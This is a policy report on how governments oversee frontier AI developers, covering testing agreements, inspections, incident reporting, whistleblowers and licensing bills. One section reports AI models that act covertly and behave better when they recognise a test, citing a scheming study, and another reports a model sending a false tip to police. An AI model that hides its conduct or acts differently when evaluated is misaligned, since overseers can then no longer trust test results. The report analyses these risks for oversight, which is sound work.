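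The results go back to the developer and to officials elsewhere in government, who can take part in the tests through a national security task force. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters for nuclear or biological weapons because the test questions may be secret.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is one of the few detailed public accounts of what government testing finds. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf, and continued to test it after release. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but further analysis showed that a skilled attacker could exploit them. A shorter review might have stopped at the first conclusion. However, OpenAI chose to publish this account and had an obvious interest in a story that ended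 well.

The number of evaluations is weaker evidence, since it measures how busy the office was and not whether any developer changed a decision. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out that the agreements are voluntary and the office has no permanent basis in law. Emma Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) objected to an early proposal for federal review on similar grounds, arguing that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That is a little too strong, because a developer can fix a flaw once it knows about it, but the objection holds when the developer already knows about a danger and wants to release anyway.

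The office is also weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, which the firm in the previous section's example takes in every hour and a half. In April 2026 the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has run the office since, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The staff were reportedly under a stop-work order during much of the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model and could not even communicate with other agencies, a former White House staffer wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*.

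Outsiders now have few ways to judge the work. The office has stopped publishing its safety reports, and Congress began asking why in August. Much of the testing has also become secret. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outsider can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News'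 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing a list of hacking tasks would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. But officials could publish the method, the number of models tested and how often developers fixed what the testers found without revealing the questions.

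### Testing in Britain

Britain's AISI does similar work with far more money. It has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to leave AI companies, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. AISI had early access to Mythos, and it has worked with OpenAI to test safeguards meant to stop people using models to make biological weapons.

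Britain's larger budget mostly solves the problem of skill, but AISI still has no right of entry. Its access is voluntary and can lapse quickly, as it did with American models for some months in 2026. AISI's staff also work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Developers would probably not hand over unreleased models without these agreements, but they prevent a tester who is worried about a model from telling Parliament or the press. Mint's columnist reports that staff do voice such worries in private.

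Both governments mainly test models, which reduces hidden information but does little about hidden action. A test in March cannot show whether the company weakened a filter in May, or what its own staff did with the model in between. It may not establish that the company released the version officials tested. Testers could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and later compare it with the released model's, but the developer can change many safeguards without changing the weights because they are separate software.

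Testing methods also lag behind the technology. Many AI systems now carry out long tasks by themselves, but Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they do it. Older tests checked only the final result, such as whether the system had booked the right flight, so a system could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. A tester would have to examine every step to notice the mistake.

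### What inspections change

Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had accidents. These are the more dangerous workplaces, so a simple comparison makes inspections look harmful. Such a comparison can also make inspections look too effective, because a workplace that has had an unusually bad year will often improve anyway. California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. In a 2012 article in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

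Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. There was no detectable loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness. This is some of the best evidence on regulation, and it counts against the common claim that inspections must hurt business. But the Californian inspectors could order repairs and impose fines. AI testers mostly cannot, so their visits may achieve less. Injuries are also common enough to count, but nobody can measure how much an inspection has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

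Inspections are less effective when the inspected party knows the dates. Under the Clean Air Act, many American air quality monitors take samples only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used daily satellite measurements and found that particle pollution was on average 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap was widest when an area was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments were also about 10 per cent more likely to issue public air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some officials were helping to produce the clean readings.

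A gap of 1.6 per cent is small, and most polluters evidently did not adjust. The direction of the gap matters more for AI, because a developer has much more control over what testers see than a city has over its air. A developer knows exactly when the pre-release test takes place. The equivalent of unmonitored days is the months of internal use before the test and the period after release. The American agreements do allow testing after release, and unannounced checks on the version customers are using would be harder to prepare for.

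### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, so the company did not need to know when a test would take place. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

Regulators had already tested and passed three diesel cars when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the cars' emissions on real roads with portable equipment. One of them, a Volkswagen, exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times in this test, which the company had not designed it to pass. After the engineers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems. It admitted cheating in September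 2015, when American regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the readings. The regulators got this admission because they had the power to block sales.

An AI model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody at the developer intends it. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often look artificial. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained two models to read and reason about rules against covert actions before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in a smaller model, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

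OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement might come from the models getting better at recognizing tests. In support of this, the accompanying research paper reported that the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being evaluated than when they did not. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and the experiment cannot show how much. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with that model in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

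Officials learn less from a test if a deceptive model can recognise it. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model would deceive its users whenever that helped it finish a task. Their test catches nine in ten such models and never flags an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 2.4 per cent. Now suppose a deceptive model recognises the test half the time and behaves well when it does. After a pass, the chance is then about 12 per cent. If a deceptive model always recognises the test, the chance stays at 20 per cent, so officials learn nothing from a pass.

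A failure is as informative as before, because in this example honest models never fail. An overseer can therefore safely use a bad result to delay a release, but should be much slower to use a good result to allow one. Tests of ability are less affected than tests of behaviour, because a model that writes a working attack on a bank's software has shown that it can, whatever it believes about its surroundings. A model that fails at the task may have held back, so its failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

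Testers can make scenarios more realistic, or read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although that reasoning may be incomplete. They can also measure ordinary use, as the West Virginia engineers did. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer holds the records of that use, which contain customers' private conversations. An overseer must then either get access to the records or trust the company's summary of them.

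### Resident inspectors

Some industries have resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each operating American nuclear power site. They work there every day, walk through the plant when they choose, read its logs and attend its meetings. The commission pays them and normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff.

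An inspector inside an AI developer could see how the company trained a model, whether staff had raised objections and whether the tests it described had taken place. Outside testing mostly misses this kind of hidden action. The inspector could also help with test recognition by finding out whether the company had trained the model on something resembling the government's tests.

Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 that the company would give outside evaluators desks, access badges and a view of its training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings about risks and incidents without Anthropic's editorial control, and could say what access the company had refused. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support within hours. Ough noted that the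 industry does not always carry out such plans, citing OpenAI's "Superalignment" safety unit, which the company announced in 2023 and dissolved within a year.

OpenAI had already run a small pilot in which METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI models at work. In October the two groups reported several weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

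Researchers from the two groups saw internal code and documents and talked to technical staff, which is more access than most outside testers get. But they were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed, and they had not checked the fixes. They said they expected future reviews to be more open.

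Companies have a legitimate reason for some of these conditions, because an evaluator could take a valuable training method to a competitor. Nuclear inspectors also see confidential material, but the law requires them to protect it and requires the plant to let them in. Evaluators invited by a company depend on its goodwill, and the company can end the arrangement just when they start to find problems.

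Even inspectors who have full legal powers and work on site can miss serious problems if they don't know where to look or don't check what staff tell them. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through the reactor's thick steel lid until only a thin inner lining held back the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant throughout, but the cavity was found only in March 2002, by workers during a shutdown. The operator had given the commission misleading accounts of the lid's condition, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

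### Incident reports

Several governments now require developers to report their own safety incidents. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. California also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are one of the few ways overseers get any information about models before release.

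An incident report gives officials a chance to limit the damage and warn other companies. Several reports may show them that the same failure is occurring at different developers, which no single company could know. Anthropic has proposed federal rules with a 15-day reporting deadline and a published risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has said it wants to report incidents to the federal government and would propose a way to do it, according to Mint. A duty that covers every developer makes it easier to be honest, because a company that reports no longer looks worse than a competitor that doesn't.

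How much officials learn depends on how reporting laws define an incident, and the July break-in at Hugging Face fell outside California's definition. A company also cannot report what it hasn't noticed. Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have made Anthropic notice sooner, so an overseer would also need a rule on how closely companies must watch their own systems.

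Aviation offers one answer to companies' reluctance to report problems. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA rather than the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names and passes on the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

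Protecting those who report incidents means giving up some punishment to get much more information. This suits aviation because there are many near misses for every crash, and regulators can learn from each report. AI developers also have near misses, but removing names from their reports would hide little when only about five companies could have had the incident. Regulators would instead have to protect companies by promising not to punish them for what they report. A regulator who makes that promise for small failures can still fine a company heavily for concealing one, so that reporting is always in the company's interest.

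### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company does not disclose. Scholars of Congress have long counted whistleblowers among the "fire alarms" that alert it to problems, as the Federalist Society notes. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees had exposed 17 per cent of the cases, more than the companies' auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent).

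Of the employees who exposed fraud and were publicly named, 82 per cent were fired, left under pressure or found their jobs significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

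SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. It protects only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That law may not protect someone who reports the release of a dangerous model, because the release may well be legal. SB 53 also offers no reward for reporting. If it paid 30 per cent of its maximum fine, the reward would be $300,000, which is little to a researcher who may hold millions of dollars in shares.

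Whistleblowers could considerably reduce the penalty needed to deter a developer. In the earlier example, a company gained $40 million by cutting tests short. The overseer detected one such case in five and punished half of the cases it detected, so the penalty had to exceed $400 million to deter the company. If staff reports raised detection to one case in two, a penalty above $160 million would be enough.

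The best-known alarm in the industry so far came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Former colleagues echoed the warning, and within days Amodei promised to admit evaluators. President Trump called such fears a hoax that month. Giving up a well-paid job makes a warning more believable, but Coxon's was mostly a judgement about where the industry was heading, which officials could not check. Cameron and Gordon, writing about elections, conclude that voters will often dismiss an alarm as fake unless they can verify it with almost no effort. A regulator can investigate more than a voter can, but an employee's forecast still gives officials much less to work with than a test report that the company left out of its filing.

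Employees also have to trust whoever receives their report. The US Office of Special Counsel protects federal workers who expose wrongdoing. *Whistleblowers shun office that's supposed to protect them* (Cohen, 2025) cites former ethics officials and lawyers who said that, after President Trump fired the office's head in 2025, whistleblowers were going to Congress, the press or agencies' internal watchdogs instead, and some were reconsidering whether to come forward at all. The office denied that it would become partisan. The evidence comes from individual accounts, some from people with pending cases, rather than a count of complaints. AI employees could have similar doubts about a federal testing office whose staff now answer informally to the White House. SB 53 gives them some choice because it protects reports to both California's attorney general and federal authorities.

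## Government approval before release

An approval rule requires a company to get an official's permission before it acts, whereas fines, lawsuits and whistleblowers' reports mostly come into play afterwards. American drug makers already work under such a rule. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which AI models would reach the public once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the blog stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026). The order that President Trump signed four weeks later expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

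### How approval changes the game

In Feaver's model, the military acts, and civilians then try to find out what it did and decide whether to punish it. When release requires approval, the overseer decides before the company acts. A company could still release a model without permission, but the release would be public, so officials would hardly need to search for violations. In the earlier example, this difference reduced the penalty needed for deterrence from $400 million to $80 million.

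Requiring approval also gives a company a reason to hand over its test results quickly, since it cannot sell the model until officials have enough information to approve it. If officials can only impose fines, a company that tells them little can keep selling, because they cannot prove that it broke the rules.

Requiring approval before release leaves some of the old difficulties in place. A company can falsify the results it submits, or loosen a safeguard once it has its licence. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses its models internally, so it would be as hard to enforce a rule that staff need permission to use a new model as any other rule about conduct inside the company.

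Issuing a licence is also harder for a regulator than imposing a fine. The regulator has to judge whether a model is safe enough, often before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas a fine requires showing that the company broke a rule. The public goes without the model in the meantime, and the regulator is responsible for that loss.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. In a hypothetical example, 100 models come up for review and 10 are dangerous. Each dangerous model released does $10 billion of damage, and each safe model blocked costs its users and developer $1 billion in lost benefits. An ordinary review catches eight of the dangerous models but also fails one in 10 safe ones. A strict review, which treats every doubtful result as a failure, catches nine but fails three in 10 safe ones.

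| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 10 | 0 | $100 billion |
| Ordinary review | 2 | 9 | $29 billion |
| Strict review | 1 | 27 | $37 billion |
| Block everything | 0 | 90 | $90 billion |

The ordinary review is the cheapest policy, even though nine of the 17 models it blocks are safe. The strict review prevents one more accident, which saves $10 billion, but blocks 18 more safe models, which costs $18 billion. If each accident cost $20 billion, the strict review would cost less than the ordinary one.

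For a single model, an official who wants to keep the expected cost down should block it when:

**chance that the model is dangerous > B ÷ (B + D)**

B is the loss from blocking a safe model and D is the damage from releasing a dangerous one. Here the threshold for blocking a model is a 1 in 11 chance that it is dangerous, or about 9 per cent. A model that fails the ordinary review has an 8 in 17 chance of being dangerous, or 47 per cent, so the official should block it. A model that passes has a 2 in 83 chance, or 2.4 per cent, so the official should approve it.

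An official should block a model at a lower probability of danger when the possible damage is greater. If a dangerous model could start a pandemic costing $2 trillion, the official should block any model with more than a 0.05 per cent chance of being dangerous. Passing the ordinary review would then be far too weak a reason to approve a model. For the worst risks, a licensing system needs much better tests than it does for ordinary accidents, or a reason to think that dangerous models are very rare to begin with.

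Officials may not give equal weight to approving a harmful product and blocking a beneficial one. Economists have long criticised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as too cautious, arguing that the victims of a bad drug appear in the newspapers, while patients who would have benefited from a blocked one never find out. With AI, the pressure may instead favour approval, because the owner of a blocked model is a rich company that knows how much money it loses each day.

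Industry lobbied over the length of the review in Trump's order. An abandoned draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order has 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The firm in the earlier example would give up about $277 million in revenue by waiting 30 days, about $830 million by waiting 90, and about $130 million by waiting 14.

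### When the deadline passes

A deadline limits delay, but its effect depends on what happens if officials miss it. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the application for thalidomide, a sedative, went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency. Kelsey found the evidence of safety too weak and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. While the company waited, doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval before a company could sell a new drug.

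The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, is closer to the 1938 rule. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30, but the developer could release it if the government did not finish in time. If a thorough review occupied the agency's only specialist team for 20 days and four developers submitted models on the same day, the team would finish the third review on day 60, and the fourth developer could then release a model that nobody in government had examined. Competing developers often release models within weeks of each other, so this could happen by chance. A developer with a doubtful model would also have an incentive to submit it when the agency was busy.

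Deadlines can affect the reviews that officials finish. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's group found the pattern again in 2012. A drug does not go on sale just because the FDA misses a deadline. Reviewers would presumably be under more pressure if missing a deadline allowed an AI model to be released.

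Without a deadline, an official can punish a company by never ruling on its application, which leaves the company no decision to appeal. Developers have reason to worry about this after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Congress could set a deadline and let a company go to court if the agency misses it, while the model stays off the market until a judge decides. A slow court would delay the developer's release, but a model would not be released just because an overworked agency missed the deadline.

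### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump withdrew the May draft over concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by attributing American leadership in AI to talent and to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then sets out an invitation to developers in several steps.

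Federal agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified benchmarks for how well a model can attack computer systems and to set a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other national security officials, decides whether a model passes that threshold and so counts as a covered frontier model. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate.

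A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property limit what officials can do with the model. The government and the developer choose the partners together. BGR explains that these partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer.

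The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for releasing a model. Morrison Foerster points out that developers may still have reasons to take part, because they get some influence over the choice of partners and can build credibility with the security agencies.

The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that is poor at hacking but gives excellent help with a biological weapon would not meet it, although the developer can still submit the model to the Commerce Department's testers under the older voluntary agreements. The review also comes shortly before release, when the developer's own staff may already have used the model for months.

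On 4 August, officials went through the draft framework in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected that the rules were both secret and voluntary. Forlini quoted no official explanation and found it unclear whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else.

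The administration has defended the voluntary part more clearly than the secret part. It argues that the government can learn what it needs about dangerous models without slowing the industry. The need to hide benchmark questions from attackers does not explain why the public cannot know what a developer has to hand over or what happens if officials find a serious problem.

### How voluntary is it?

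Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes the mechanisms it creates, including the classified benchmarks and a government-run review period. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that government approval of public releases has become the practice, citing OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6. Forlini reported that in July Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

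The order contains no penalty for declining to take part, but any developer that thinks of declining knows how the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June. The expected penalty in the deterrence condition therefore comes from export control law.

Developers therefore face something close to an approval requirement without the protections a statute could provide, such as a public standard, a binding deadline for the government and a right of appeal. Even a company could argue for a licensing law on these grounds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, before the politics in Washington turned against the idea.

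### Five proposals

In September 2025 two senators proposed banning the sale of any advanced AI system until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Congress did not pass it, and the main proposals of late 2026 put the job elsewhere, usually in the Commerce Department.

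The table compares five of them. Its sources are *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares three bills; MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act; the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) for the FRONTIER Act as first introduced; and *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) for Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block, and on what standard | Internal use | Timing | State laws |
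|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Commerce Secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Covered | No wait before release; orders last 45 or 90 days | July text bars new state rules on the same subjects; revised version keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | New Commerce regulator, by withholding approval; criteria unclear from early reports | Unclear from early reports | Approval before release | Keeps stronger ones |
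| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet federal standards | Covered, with tests before use | Emergency orders almost at once; most rules after 18 months | Keeps stronger ones |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations on cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | Unclear from early reports | 30 days, plus a possible 30; release allowed if the review is late | No effect reported |
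| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, for a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | An order can cover use as well as release | No wait before release | Overrides some; company says it will revise the wording |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval for every covered release. The American AI Security Act comes close, but it treats a model as approved if the review is late. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are essentially emergency-order systems with testing added. Under both, a developer may release a model unless the government makes a case against it.

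The difference matters because it determines who has to prove what. In the earlier example, a model that failed the ordinary review had a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous, and officials were right to block it because the threshold was 9 per cent. If the government instead had to convince a judge that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, it would lose every case, because 47 per cent falls short of that standard. All 10 dangerous models would reach the public, just as they would without a review. Anthropic's draft refers to a "foreseeable" risk, so a judge might accept a lower probability, but the government would still have the burden of proof.

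The draft also tells the judge to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators. Commerce could not define what counts as a safe model or set standards for the evaluators, who would certify themselves.

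Hashim attributes these choices to the government's recent treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon has tried to cut the company off from its customers, so it has good reason to want judges to review officials' future decisions. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Amodei's legislative principles of 30 November go much further. They include government power to block unsafe models and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support a bill to implement it.

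The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department a quicker remedy. A private verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a final one. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.

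Defying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The maximum fine is just enough to cancel the gain of about $9.25 million a day that the firm in the earlier example would make from an early release, but the bill's ordinary fine of $1 million a day would be too small. The July version would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which might have prevented a repeat of the June export controls.

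The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's testers limit how fast a company's models improve and how far it automates its own research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills they compare, and note that it is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Their main objection is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Maloy defends the bill in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), arguing that companies should show "they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use.

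Federal proposals on state AI law changed within months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would displace stronger state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte, a Republican and the FRONTIER Act's co-author, had not signed on to the revised version.

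In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to license the companies themselves, with charters they would have to renew every 10 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

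Any of these would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The Associated Press reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hold back the industry. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take the votes of about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

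### Can officials judge a model?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Common Dreams reports that they warn of "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as before with official approval.

The best reply is that an imperfect test can still be worth having. In the invented example, a review that missed two in 10 dangerous models cut the total cost from $100 billion to $29 billion. But this reply weakens as the possible damage grows, and Westover and Sheffield are worried about damage that is about as large as possible. Their argument is a reason to treat a pass as showing only that officials found no grounds to block the model, which is much weaker than showing that the model is safe.

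Official approval sometimes protects a company from lawsuits, and a legislature can specify in law whether it does. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device bars most suits under state law over its safety. In 2009 it held that approval of a drug's label does not bar a suit over inadequate warnings. An AI licensing law that copied the rule for devices would remove much of the pressure that liability puts on developers. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

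Officials also need enough staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the bill's tasks for a single new office, including licensing private verifiers, writing the rules for their reports, reviewing every incident report and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* identifies two strong options for testing, the Commerce Department's office or private verifiers. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer prefers government testing because outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances. The Commerce office has staff with clearances or can borrow them, but with a budget of $10 million a year it would be a bottleneck under any law that made every release wait for it.

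### Delay and competition

Schiff argues for binding rules because each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him on "too much of a collective action problem". A waiting period that binds every developer removes that fear. Leading companies can evidently tolerate some delay. Amodei has said Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security.

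Users still go a month without the model. If it is good at finding security flaws, defenders lose a month in which they could have used it to repair software. Giving trusted partners early access reduces that loss, but it lets officials and developers choose who gets protected first, and a hospital they don't choose has to wait for the public release.

Licensing can also protect large companies from small ones. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.07 per cent of revenue for a firm taking in $68 billion, but 1 per cent for one taking in $5 billion. Most of the proposals address this by exempting smaller firms. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a private verifier only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue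 exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion.

This protects start-ups, and a company large enough to cross those thresholds can usually afford to comply. But spending is only a rough guide to danger. As training becomes cheaper, a firm below the threshold may build a model as capable as one that needed a licence two years earlier. The NSA's threshold avoids this problem because it is based on what the model can do. However, someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets that threshold, and a small developer has little reason to volunteer.

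### Open and foreign models

Approval matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall the copies. In the formula above, D is larger for these models because the damage continues after officials notice it, so the threshold for blocking is lower. B may also be larger, because researchers and small companies get more from a model they can study and change than from one they can only rent. A regulator that blocked most open releases would therefore protect the firms that rent out their models.

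An American licence requirement cannot stop a developer in China from publishing a model. US law can bind a foreign company that sells to American customers, but a developer can release a model as a free download without selling anything to them. A second bill by Gottheimer, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and out of software that agencies buy, according to MeriTalk. Private users could still download the models, and criminals would do so even if it were banned.

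Licensing can reduce the danger from an American model even if a foreign developer later releases an equally capable one, although opponents conclude that it would only hold back American companies. Suppose the NSA delays an American open-weight model that is good at hacking, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one four months later. The review would give banks and software companies four months to find and repair the flaws that both models can exploit. The same delay is worth less for biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population in four months.

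## Orders and requests to withhold a model

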